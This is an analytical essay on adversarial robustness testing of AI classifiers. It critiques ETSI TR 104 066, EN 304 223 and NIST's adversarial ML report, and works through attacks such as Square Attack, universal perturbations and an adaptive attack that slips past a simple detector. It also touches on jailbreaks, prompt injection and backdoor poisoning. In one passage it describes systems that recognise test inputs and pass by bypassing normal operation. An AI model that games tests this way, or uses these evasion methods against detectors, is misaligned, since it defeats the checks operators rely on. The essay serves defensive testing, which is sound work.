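Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, needs scores but makes no attempt to estimate a gradient. The L∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of a stripe randomly raised or lowered by ε. It then repeats the following steps:

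1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, randomly choose whether to raise or lower the whole square by ε relative to the original picture.
3. Query the model and calculate its score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class.
4. Keep the square if this margin has fallen. Stop if it is below zero, because the model's answer is then wrong.

The squares shrink as the search proceeds. In a CIFAR10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a search that starts by changing a tenth of the picture would use squares of 10 by 10 pixels at first and single pixels near the end. Nearly every pixel stays at the edge of the budget throughout, so the attack uses almost all of the change it is allowed. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the attack can outperform gradient-based, full-knowledge attacks on standard benchmarks, so an attack that has no knowledge of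 the model's internals is not necessarily a weaker test.

ETSI describes Square Attack as having "high query efficiency" in its text but grades it low in its table. The text is closer to the evidence. On ImageNet, the attack needed between about a third and a half as many queries as the best earlier method of its kind. Its standard schedule allows 10,000 queries per picture, yet ZOO, with a limit of 384,000, gets the better grade. The comparison isn't quite fair to ZOO, which tries to find the smallest change rather than any change below a set size. But ETSI also contradicts itself on GenAttack, which breeds adversarial examples with a genetic algorithm. It writes that GenAttack can need fewer queries than ZOO, then grades it lower for query efficiency. These grades are therefore unreliable for a tester who has to pay for each query.

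### One change for many pictures

All the attacks above calculate a separate change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that fools a network on most pictures. It has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first limits the size of the pattern to ξ, which has the same role as ε. In the second, k(x) is the network's answer for picture x, and δ is the share of pictures that the pattern may fail to fool. The algorithm goes through a set of pictures one by one. If the current pattern does not yet fool the network on a picture, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that does, and the algorithm adds this change to the pattern and scales or clips the result back to size ξ. It repeats this until the pattern fools the network on enough pictures.

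With an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255, the patterns changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of new pictures. This "fooling rate" counts every changed answer, including those that were already wrong, so it is not an error rate. One of the six networks, CaffeNet, got 42.6% of unaltered pictures wrong in the *DeepFool* experiments, so subtracting its fooling rate from 100% would not give its robust accuracy.

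ETSI puts universal perturbations in the zero-knowledge group, but calculating one with DeepFool requires the network's gradients. The label fits only an attacker who applies a finished pattern to a model they know nothing about. This threat is realistic because the attacker needs no computation during the attack, but it is weaker than the attack ETSI describes. A pattern made for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of that network's answers, but only 39% to 46% of the answers of the other five networks tested.

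### Choosing attacks from the catalogue

FAB has the best overall grades in ETSI's table. It improves on DeepFool by favouring points near the original picture and by stepping back towards it after finding an error. But in Croce and Hein's tests, FAB failed completely against k-Winners-Take-All, while Square Attack, which has low and medium grades, was the most effective attack. None of ETSI's columns covers whether an attack still works when a defence has spoiled the gradient, which is what a tester most needs to know.

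AutoAttack largely avoids this problem by combining different attacks. ETSI describes most of these: Auto-PGD (the version of PGD that sets its own step size), FAB and Square Attack. It cites the paper that introduced AutoAttack, but only as the source for Auto-PGD. It does not suggest running the attacks together, and its general advice to combine techniques concerns the stages of a test. It also leaves out AutoAttack's alternative loss function, which can expose weaknesses that the usual one misses.

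For an image classifier, a tester could reasonably start with AutoAttack and add the spatial attack, which covers changes that an L∞ or L2 budget excludes. If the product shows users only a final answer, the Boundary Attack or one of its faster successors would show what an outsider could do. A system with its own defence also needs an attack designed for that defence, which a tester will not find in any catalogue.

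### A 2024 report with references from 2021

ETSI published TR 104 066 in July 2024, but the newest of its 43 numbered references dates from June 2021. Most of its examples concern images. ETSI notes that adversarial examples are possible for any kind of data, but its catalogue does not include jailbreaks, prompt injection or any other attack that works by writing instructions to a language model. Its quality grades would not apply to such attacks because they depend on distance. The numbered references also omit the work of Athalye and colleagues on obfuscated gradients and of Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks, both of which appeared before June 2021.

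ETSI does not seem to have revised *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024). In June 2026, the report's catalogue entry at iTeh, a company that sells standards, still showed version 1.1.1. The entry also misleadingly gave the status as "Not Published" and the current stage as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)". OJ normally stands for the EU's Official Journal, but the report had not gained legal effect under EU law, because a technical report cannot be a harmonised standard.

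Other ETSI documents cover newer systems. EN 304 223 covers prompt injection, according to Wired-Gov, a news service for the British public sector. ETSI says the guide to that standard, TR 104 128, includes chatbots for customer service and health advice among its examples. These documents set out and explain security requirements, so they do not replace a catalogue of test methods.

The closest thing to a newer testing document is TR 103 910, from ETSI's committee on testing methods rather than TC SAI. *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes it as a guide to testing machine learning systems, with metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security. Fraunhofer FOKUS also describes TS 104 008, which sets out a procedure for auditing AI systems continuously instead of once. Continuous auditing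 would suit attack-based testing well, provided the auditor updates the attacks as well as repeating them.

### Stored adversarial examples

ETSI argues that the transfer of adversarial examples between models saves testers effort and makes "building a database of adversarial samples justifiable".

Running the database's stored pictures through a model takes much less computation than attacking it, and any error they cause is as valid as one from a new attack. The pictures can also show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. But a pass means very little, as a second version of the three-input classifier shows.

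Suppose this version has the weights (−1, 2, 0.5). It gives the original input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 0.1, so it also outputs "positive". The stored example (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which fooled the first classifier, scores 0.35, so the tester records a pass. A new FGSM attack with the same budget of 0.1 produces (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which scores −0.25 and flips the decision. The second classifier is easier to fool, since it fails at any budget above about 0.029, compared with 0.086 for the first.

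Developers can also train on a database once they have seen it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a network extra training on pictures altered with a stored pool of ten universal perturbations. They then calculated a new perturbation for the retrained network. It changed the network's answer on 76.2% of pictures, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. Testing only with the ten stored perturbations would probably have made the network look considerably safer.

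A database is therefore a sensible first check, since any failure reveals a vulnerability. If the model passes, the tester still has to attack the model itself and any defence it has, because an adaptive attack depends on details that nobody knew when the database was filled.

### Systems that recognise the test

In a note at the start of its clause on testing techniques, ETSI warns that a system must not be designed to recognise the adversarial examples in a test and pass by "bypassing normal operation". Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during the tests.

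The warning is sound, but ETSI does not explain how to check for such behaviour, and a fixed database makes cheating easy. A developer who has the stored pictures could add a list of them, with the correct answers, to the system, which would then score 100% without becoming more robust. The model may also memorise the pictures without anyone intending it, if they are public and end up in the training data.

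Detecting adversarial examples can also be a legitimate defence. ETSI notes that Square Attack can be easy to detect, and that defending against it also helps against other attacks that fill regions of an image with repeated patterns. A detector that works the same way for every customer is part of the system's normal operation, but a tester should still find out whether it detects manipulation in general or only the stripes and squares that one published algorithm produces.

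As precautions, the tester can attack the same version that customers receive, keep some of the test pictures secret, and generate new adversarial examples for each assessment. The tester can also change each stored picture very slightly. If a model handles the originals almost perfectly but fails on many of the changed copies, it has probably overfitted to the originals.

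## How ETSI decides whether a test was passed and when to stop

Clauses 5 and 6 of ETSI TR 104 066 cover how a tester decides, after running an attack, whether each output counts as an error and whether to keep searching. A test case fails if it reveals a vulnerability and passes if "no vulnerability has been detected".

A pass in this sense means only that a particular search found no adversarial example. If FGSM finds none for a picture and PGD then finds one, the FGSM case passed and the PGD case failed. Both verdicts are correct, although the model never changed. Such a pass is a weaker claim than the one in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, which requires an assessor to consider a system robust once its result is below the threshold.

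ETSI also points out that a system that keeps learning may later give a different output for the same input, so a pass can become outdated. A pass covers only the machine learning component, because TR 104 066 leaves out integration testing. A road-sign classifier could therefore pass on its own and still fail in a car whose software resizes the camera's pictures first.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one case, and the sensible choice is the original picture. PGD with 100 steps produces 100 altered versions of each picture. If at least one version causes an error for 380 of 1,000 pictures, the failure rate is 38%. Counting all 100,000 versions separately, of which perhaps 3,800 cause an error, could give a rate of 3.8% from the same run.

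### Deciding whether an output is wrong

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a test case has passed. For ordinary software, testers usually compare the output with the expected result. ETSI explains that this is harder for AI because testers don't know all the expected results in advance. For example, nobody can list every acceptable answer from a chatbot.

Attacks on image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because the correct label rarely changes when the perturbation stays within ε. ETSI's clause on oracles does not mention this exception, but it describes several substitutes for a known answer.

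The crudest substitute is to check for "Not a Number", the value that some programming languages return when a calculation fails. This finds numerical faults in the software. An adversarial example normally produces a valid but wrong output, so this oracle would miss it.

A statistical oracle gives a probability instead of a definite verdict. Suppose a fraud detector normally flags about 10 in every 1,000 transactions, with a standard deviation of about 3. If it flags 30 in a batch of 1,000, something has almost certainly changed. But if an attacker gets three fraudulent transactions past it, the detector flags seven instead of ten, which is within normal variation. A statistical oracle is therefore better at detecting broad changes in behaviour than a few successful attacks.

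In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to the system under test and to a reference system that does the same job. If the outputs differ, ETSI tells the tester to assume that the system under test is wrong. That assumption can be mistaken, as the two small classifiers from the previous section show. Both correctly output "positive" for (0.5, 0.2, 0.4). For the altered input (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the classifier with weights (−1, 2, 0.5) scores 0.35, which is still correct, but the one with weights (1, −2, 0.5) scores −0.05, which is wrong. If the tester uses the second classifier as the reference, the first one fails the test even though its answer is correct.

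A wrong pass is more worrying for attack tests than a wrong failure. Suppose the classifier with weights (1, −2, 0.5) is under test and the reference has weights (0.9, −2, 0.5). The altered input scores −0.09 on the reference, so both systems output "negative" and the case passes. ETSI warns that undiscovered errors in the reference can cause both wrong passes and wrong failures. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so two systems are especially likely to share this kind of error.

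Metamorphic relations are the best fit for attack tests. The tester specifies how a change to the input should affect the output, without needing to know the correct output. For example, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 should not change the predicted class, and an attack searches for inputs that violate this relation. The tester can therefore use unlabelled pictures, but will miss any picture that the model puts in the same wrong class before and after the change.

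According to ETSI, the difficulty is finding good relations. This is fairly easy for small pixel changes but harder for fraud detection, where raising a payment from €900 to €1,000 might legitimately change the answer. A relation that is too broad fails the model for reacting correctly, and one that is too narrow leaves real attacks out of the test.

### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run, and testers often stop when it reaches a target. Neuron coverage, a similar measure for neural networks, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold during the tests.

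This example has four neurons, three test inputs and a threshold of zero:

| Neuron | Input A | Input B | Input C | Active at least once? | Active every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Three of the four neurons were active at least once, so coverage is 75%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, only neurons 1 and 2 count as active, and the same tests give 50% coverage.

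ETSI's printed formula gives a different result, 25% in the example, because it counts a neuron only if its output exceeds the threshold "for all elements from the test input set". Adding tests can therefore lower coverage but never raise it. Input A alone covers 50% of the neurons, and adding input B cuts this to 25%, even though the two inputs together exercise more of the network. ETSI's formula for a related metric, k-multisection coverage, requires only one suitable test input. To measure progress, a tester would need to apply the same rule to neuron coverage.

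K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range on the training data into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If neuron 1 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 5, its test outputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 reach three of the five sections.

Neuron boundary coverage measures whether tests produce neuron outputs outside the training range. Full coverage is often impossible because ReLU neurons, a common type, never output less than zero. If such a neuron's lowest output in training was zero, no test can produce a lower one.

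The surprise metrics in ETSI's list instead measure how much the network's internal activity on a new input differs from its activity on the training data. They can help a tester choose unfamiliar inputs, but such inputs may still be easy to classify, and an adversarial example may not score as unusual.

### Why coverage is not enough

A network with high coverage can still be easy to attack. The three-input classifier with weights (1, −2, 0.5) has only one neuron, if we count its score as the neuron's output. The ordinary input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.3, which is above zero, so this one correctly classified input gives 100% coverage. Yet FGSM can flip the decision with a budget of 0.1.

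The comparison with code coverage is weak. Running a faulty line of code often exposes the fault, but a neuron's effect depends on how strongly it responds and on what the other neurons are doing, so an adversarial example can exploit a rare combination of neurons that have each been active many times. Coverage is still useful for finding gaps in the tests. In the example with four neurons, the tests never activated neuron 4, so the network's behavior when that neuron responds is untested.

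ETSI states that testers should not rely on these metrics alone, and cites 2019 work by Dong and colleagues. According to ETSI, they examined whether testing guided by coverage metrics, followed by adversarial training, makes a network more robust to adversarial examples, and concluded that relying on the metrics is not sufficient to achieve this.

That conclusion is about improving a network, whereas a stop criterion has to show when testers have searched enough. The two are related, since a metric that does not lead to a more robust network is a poor sign that testers have found the network's weaknesses. Coverage may still be useful even if it is "not sufficient", and ETSI does not claim otherwise.

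### Stop criteria based on robustness

Because coverage is inadequate, ETSI proposes stopping when the network reaches a robustness goal "to be specified before testing". Setting the goal first is good practice, since a tester who can stop at any time may stop when the result looks good. However, the properties that ETSI suggests for the goal are problematic.

One is the Lipschitz constant, here called K, which limits how fast a function's output can change:

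|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

K is the smallest number for which this holds for every pair of inputs. For a single layer, ETSI's rule is to add up the absolute values of the weights leading into each neuron and take the largest total. For the three-input classifier, this gives 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. Its score for (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) is 0.3, so no L∞ change smaller than 0.3 / 3.5, or about 0.086, can flip the decision. FGSM reached the same limit earlier.

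ETSI adds that, in general, a network with a smaller K could be considered more robust, but K has to be compared with the score, as in the calculation above. Dividing all the classifier's weights by 1,000 reduces K from 3.5 to 0.0035, yet every decision stays the same and the attack still succeeds at 0.086. A goal that sets a maximum for K is therefore easy to meet without making the model any harder to attack.

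The usual way to get a constant for a deeper network is to multiply the constants of its layers, which can greatly overstate how sensitive the network is. Suppose a developer rebuilds the three-input classifier with two hidden ReLU neurons, one with weights (1, −2, 0.5) and the other with weights (−1, 2, −0.5), and subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. The final score is the same as before for every input. But the layers have constants of 3.5 and 2, which multiply to 7, so the guarantee now covers changes only up to 0.043, and the rebuilt version misses a goal of 0.08 that the original meets.

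Calculating the exact constant for the whole network would avoid this, but ETSI warns that doing so "might be computationally expensive or infeasible". ETSI also lists CLEVER, a score based on extreme value theory, but the score only estimates the smallest harmful change, so it cannot prove that a goal has been met.

Local adversarial robustness is closer to what a tester wants to know. It is the largest distance δ around one input within which the model's answer stays the same. δ is about 0.086 for (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and half that for (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), which scores only 0.15. Because δ varies between inputs, a goal has to specify how many inputs must reach a given δ, for example that at least 60% of the test pictures are correctly classified and have a δ of at least 8/255. Requiring correct classification matters because ETSI's definition considers only whether the model's answer changes, so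 an input that always gets the same wrong answer can count as perfectly robust.

Global adversarial robustness extends the requirement to all inputs. No two-class classifier could meet this requirement literally, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary between the classes. ETSI's formal definition instead limits how much the output for a class may change when the input moves by up to δ. If the limit is too high, a classifier can satisfy the definition and still change its decision. The three-input classifier satisfies it for δ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.35, but an attack of size 0.1 flips its decision. ETSI concedes that checking global robustness, too, can be computationally infeasible for large networks.

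### Stopping when nobody can calculate the answer

An attack can show that a model misses a robustness goal, but not that it meets one. If the goal is for 600 of 1,000 pictures to withstand every change up to 8/255 and only 550 survive an attack, the tester can stop. If 620 survive, running the attack for longer cannot confirm that the model meets the goal.

ETSI's claim that machine learning offers "explicit stop criteria" that let testers measure security directly is therefore too optimistic. It holds for small networks that formal verification can handle. For large networks, the criteria describe the right property but don't give testers a practical way to establish it.

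A tester can instead set a rule for how much effort to make. For example, the tester might run AutoAttack, an adaptive attack designed by someone who has studied the defence, and random restarts until ten in a row break no new pictures. If the number of unbroken pictures falls from 620 to 608 and then levels off at 604, more runs of the same attack are unlikely to break many more.

A different attack might still succeed, as the results of the two versions of PGD on the 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues show. The test report should therefore give the stopping rule with the result, so that readers can see whether the tester stopped because the model missed the goal, the search levelled off or the money ran out.

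### What EN 304 223 requires

TR 104 066 is a technical report, so nobody has to follow any of this. EN 304 223 is a European Standard with requirements, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. It assigns duties mainly to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy and maintain it. One organisation can be both. These are the provisions most relevant to attack testing:

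| Provision | Who | Verb | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers and operators | Shall | Ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators | Shall | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Shall | Ensure that everything they release to operators or end-users has gone through testing as part of a security assessment |
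| 5.2.5-2 | Operators | Shall | Test before deployment, with support from developers |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Developers and operators | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Should | Share test findings with operators |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Should | Treat a major update as a new model and test again |

Developers therefore cannot release an untested model and claim conformity, and operators cannot rely solely on the developer's tests. But the provisions do not specify an attack, a perturbation budget, a pass mark or an interval for repeating tests, and they recommend but do not require retesting after a major update.

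A developer could arguably satisfy provision 5.2.5-1 without running an attack-based test. The provision requires testing "as part of a security assessment process", and a conventional penetration test, in which experts try to break into the software around the model, seems to qualify even though it might never check how the classifier responds to altered pictures.

Provision 5.1.2-2 looks much stricter because it requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers adversarial examples and prompt injection. Without a limit on the attack, no realistic image classifier could literally meet the requirement.

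Other provisions suggest a weaker reading of "withstand". ETSI lets operators consider cost and their organisation's risk tolerance when choosing controls, and acknowledges that risk will remain afterwards. "Withstand" therefore probably means coping with the threats the organisation has identified, to a degree it finds acceptable. Under that reading, two companies could test the same model, get the same result and reach opposite conclusions about whether it conforms.

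This makes the organisation's threat analysis very important. The standard requires one, but its examples of AI-specific attacks to consider are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The first corrupts training data, and the other two extract information about it. An organisation that considered only these attacks could overlook adversarial examples.

### What the guide adds

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, May 2025) gives examples of how to meet each provision of the technical specification that later became EN 304 223. It is much more specific about what to test, and it recommends basing the scope of testing on the threats in the organisation's threat model.

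The example closest to a classic attack-based test is a company that retrains an openly available model to detect fraudulent payments. ETSI suggests testing the model with evasion attacks, including before deployment, and using adversarial examples in penetration tests. In an evasion attack, someone manipulates an input to get a wrong output. For a chatbot, the examples focus on instructions hidden in uploaded PDF files. For a company that provides a large language model, they focus on jailbreaks and red teaming, in which experts act as attackers.

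The most useful detail is an example of sharing results, in which the fraud company tells its customers that the detector is worse at rejecting evasion attacks when a payment goes to a vendor the customer has legitimately used before. A single robust accuracy figure would not show this difference. An operator who knows about it can respond, for instance by adding another check for those payments.

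The guide also names two open-source tools for adversarial testing, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, but leaves the choice of attack and its settings to the tester. It sets no perturbation budget, and a limit on pixel changes would not be useful for payments. The tester would need to work out which details a fraudster can change, such as the amount or the timing, and which they can't, such as the account's past transactions.

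ETSI defines "regularly" by risk, from continuous or daily action in high-risk cases to quarterly or annual in lower-risk ones. One chatbot example mentions an annual penetration test only to suggest adding attacks on language models to it. In other examples, automated tests are part of the development process and would catch changes between annual tests.

The guide refers readers to TR 104 066 under several of the testing provisions, but EN 304 223 itself does not. A developer can therefore start from the requirement to test, find evasion attacks in the guide's examples, and then look up FGSM or Square Attack in the technical report. The only requirement here is the general one to test. ETSI states that the examples are not exhaustive and that organisations can meet the provisions in other ways.

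### Checking conformity

TR 104 128 also does not explain how to verify that an organisation has met each provision. ETSI leaves that to TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)". EN 304 223 describes TS 104 216 in its introduction as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard, but gives no version or date for it, so the reference does not show whether ETSI has published it.

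TS 104 216 is the natural place to define what evidence an assessor should accept for "withstand" and "tested", since much otherwise depends on the individual assessor. It could require the developer to show the threat model, the attacks and their settings, and the reason for stopping, without prescribing one attack for every system. It could also specify what the assessor should do if any of these is missing.

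TS 104 008, the procedure for continuous auditing, is a separate document from the companion to EN 304 223, though the two have similar numbers. ETSI (2026) describes it as covering quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security.

### A European Standard without presumption of conformity

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards, according to the standard. Adoption makes it a national standard across much of Europe, but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A company that conforms to it gains no presumption of conformity with Article 15 unless the Official Journal cites it for that purpose.

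The cover of ETSI's EN 304 223 has the label "European Standard", while the cover of *Cybersecurity requirements for routers, modems intended for the connection to the internet* (2026), ETSI's July 2026 draft for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, has "Harmonised European Standard". The label alone has no legal effect, but it shows that ETSI wrote the draft, and not EN 304 223, to serve as a harmonised standard.

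ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as "positioned to support" the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, especially for high-risk systems. This wording can be misread, because the same article gives JTC 21 responsibility for the standards that will underpin the Act. JTC 21 has its own cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, which CEN-CENELEC's catalogue links to the AI Act and lists as having gone out for enquiry on 7 May 2026. A company can use test results gathered for EN 304 223 as evidence of its security work, but it would have to show separately that they meet the Act's requirements.

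## NIST's call for adaptive attacks

EN 304 223 requires developers to test their AI systems but lets them decide how hard to attack. NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is voluntary but much clearer about how hard the attacks should be. Vassilev and colleagues write that mitigations "need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks". They don't define "strong", and most of their report classifies attacks rather than explaining how to test for them.

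### Where evasion fits

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. They then sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. These are some of the main classes:

| Attack | Stage | Attacker's goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Wrong output (integrity) | Control of inputs |
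| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Disrupted service (availability) | Queries |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Information about training data (privacy) | Queries |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and deployment | Wrong output when a trigger is present (integrity) | Control of training data and inputs |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | Forbidden output (misuse) | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Disruption, wrong output or private data | Control of a web page, email or other resource |

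Adversarial examples belong to the first row. NIST calls the capability "testing data control", meaning control over the inputs to a deployed model, not over the developer's test set.

A good result in an evasion test is weak evidence of robustness to the attacks in the other rows. Suppose someone slips pictures of stop signs with a yellow square into a road-sign classifier's training data and labels them "speed limit". The classifier may learn to output "speed limit" for any sign with that square. PGD with a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel too little to add a yellow square, so the model could do well in the test and still contain the backdoor.

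Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge and treat adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can have full access to a model and still ignore its defence. For example, FGSM used the gradient of the classifier that rounds its inputs, even though that gradient was useless. An attacker can also adapt to a defence using only the model's outputs. Labelling a test "white-box" therefore does not show whether anyone designed the attack for the defence in question.

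Each class of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev suggests that the index of these codes will help industry build "compliance-checking products". The codes are useful for checking which kinds of attack a supplier has considered, but not how well it tested, because a single step of FGSM and a week of adaptive attacks would both come under NISTAML.022. NIST has also announced a correction for page x, where the index begins, which is worth checking before building such a product.

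The same slides call the report "the standard", which is misleading. The report states that it is not a standard, and it contains no conformity rules against which a product could be checked.

### Threats rather than test cases

Many of the attacks in ETSI's catalogue also appear in NIST's report, including L-BFGS, FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, PGD, universal perturbations and the Boundary Attack. Vassilev and colleagues use them to show what attackers can do. They don't grade the attacks, recommend settings or say which to run together, and they mention neither Square Attack nor AutoAttack in their section on evasion.

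Their descriptions are too short to program from. For example, they write that PGD "minimizes the loss function". This is correct for a targeted attack, but a tester who minimised the loss for the correct answer would help the model classify the input correctly. For the classifier with weights (1, −2, 0.5), one such step with ε = 0.1 would change (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.5) and raise the score from 0.3 to 0.65. The model would look perfectly robust because the attack would fail every time.

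The report is more useful as a reminder of what a test might leave out. An attack on a real road sign has to keep working as the lighting and the car's distance and angle change. Expectation over transformation is a technique for finding an adversarial example that still works under many such changes. A tester who only alters image files can't tell whether the attack would work on a printed sign.

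Attacks can also make a system look worse than it is. The values in a network traffic record, for instance, depend on each other. If a connection sent 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average packet must be 500 bytes. An attack that treats each value as independent might raise the average to 510 and leave the other two alone, although no real connection could produce that record. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies that found this problem when researchers applied attacks designed for images to security data and fooled the model with inputs no attacker could have sent. A tester therefore has to check that each altered input is possible before counting it as a successful attack.

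### What makes an attack adaptive

NIST calls for strong attacks because defences have passed weak tests and then been broken. Vassilev and colleagues cite the studies by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues, as well as work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Suppose a developer protects the three-input classifier with a detector that rejects any input whose second value is above 0.25. FGSM raises the second value by the full ε, and the attack fails for every ε. If ε is above 0.05, the detector rejects the result, and if ε is 0.05 or less, the change is too small to flip the decision.

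An attacker who knows about the detector would raise the second value only to 0.25 and rely more on the other two. With ε = 0.15, this gives (0.35, 0.25, 0.25), which passes the detector and scores −0.025, so the decision flips. The detector makes the attack harder, since the smallest ε that succeeds rises from about 0.086 to 0.133. But a tester who ran only FGSM would conclude that no attack of any size could succeed.

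Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly. A supplier who can't make a classifier robust therefore shouldn't expect detecting adversarial examples to be easier.

NIST's call for adaptive attacks concerns defences, so it adds little for a plain classifier without one. AutoAttack may be enough to test such a classifier. However, many systems include steps that act as defences even if nobody thinks of them that way, such as compressing images or rejecting blurred ones, and a tester has to account for these too.

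The developers of a defence are often best placed to design an adaptive attack against it, because they know how it works. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers who propose a mitigation should also try to break it. They acknowledge that this is difficult and time-consuming, which leads to less rigorous testing. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because their product looks better if the attack fails. Using independent testers, as ETSI recommends, would help, provided the developer gives them the code and explains the defence.

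Vassilev and colleagues add that a good mitigation has to withstand unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. Testers cannot run an attack that nobody has foreseen, so the closest substitute is an adaptive attack, which at least goes beyond the attacks that existed when the developer designed the defence.

### Three defences that have held up better

Vassilev and colleagues single out adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three defences that have "proven to be resilient" against evasion attacks, though the evidence for each is different.

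The only evidence that an adversarially trained model is robust comes from attacks that failed against it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, training against stronger attacks makes a model more resilient, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Randomised smoothing provides a proof. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets the same answer. Then no change to the input with an L2 distance below R can alter the system's output:

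R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so it converts the share p into a number of standard deviations. For the three-input classifier and the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), noise with σ = 0.25 leaves the answer "positive" about 70% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.524, so R is 0.25 × 0.524, or 0.131. This exactly matches the distance to the decision boundary that DeepFool's formula gave earlier, because the classifier is linear.

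Nobody can try all possible noise, so the tester estimates p from a sample. If 700 of 1,000 noisy copies come out "positive", the tester can be about 95% confident that p is at least 0.676, which lowers R to 0.114. This guarantee requires no attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method typically certifies only some of the test inputs, and it also reduces accuracy. For an input near the boundary, p is close to one half and R is close to zero.

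Formal verification also provides a proof. Early tools could handle only small networks. Later tools can handle larger ones, but Vassilev and colleagues still describe them as computationally intensive, hard to scale and limited in the kinds of arithmetic they support. They point out that even in aviation and cryptography, where formal methods have a long history, people use them mainly where regulations require it.

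Verification is a little odd to list as a defence, because it doesn't make a model more robust. If the proof fails, the developer still has to change the model. The three approaches work better together. For example, a developer can use adversarial training to improve a model and verification to check part of the result.

"Resilient" is also a relative term here, since Vassilev and colleagues conclude that designing models that both resist evasion and stay accurate is still an open problem.

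### Comparing defences fairly

Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They want standardised benchmarks, and they want researchers to measure robustness, accuracy and other properties together.

The proposed tool for comparing defences is a Pareto plot of accuracy against robustness. A defence that is better on both is the clear choice. If one defence is more accurate and the other more robust, the organisation has to decide which property matters more.

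The plot is a good idea, but it is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure robustness. In the original papers, k-Winners-Take-All was more robust than adversarial training but less accurate on unaltered pictures, so it seemed a reasonable choice for someone who cared most about robustness. Testing with AutoAttack then showed that it was worse on both measures, and that the apparent trade-off had come from a weak test.

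Adaptive attacks are also difficult to fit into standardised benchmarks. Benchmarks make results comparable by giving every defence the same test, but an adaptive attack is different for each defence. A fair comparison probably needs a common set of attacks, followed by a similar amount of expert effort spent attacking each defence.

### Simple tricks against a phishing detector

Most research on attacks concerns optimisation-based methods, but criminals may not need them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial system that analyses images of web pages to detect phishing, meaning pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. The system passed pages it could not confidently classify to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these pages, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and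 blurring, without calculating any gradients.

The finding casts doubt on tests that allow only tiny changes to each pixel. If an attacker covers a white part of a logo with a black box, each covered pixel changes by the full brightness range, about 32 times as much as a budget of 8/255 allows. PGD with that budget would never produce such a change, so a detector could do very well in the test and still miss the tricks that real attackers used.

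The study could have missed attackers who use optimisation, though, because all 4,600 cases were ones where the system was uncertain. If a strong attack had made the system confident that a phishing page was safe, the page would not have reached the analysts. The 100 examples also make up only about 2% of the uncertain cases, so they don't show how often attacks happen or succeed overall.

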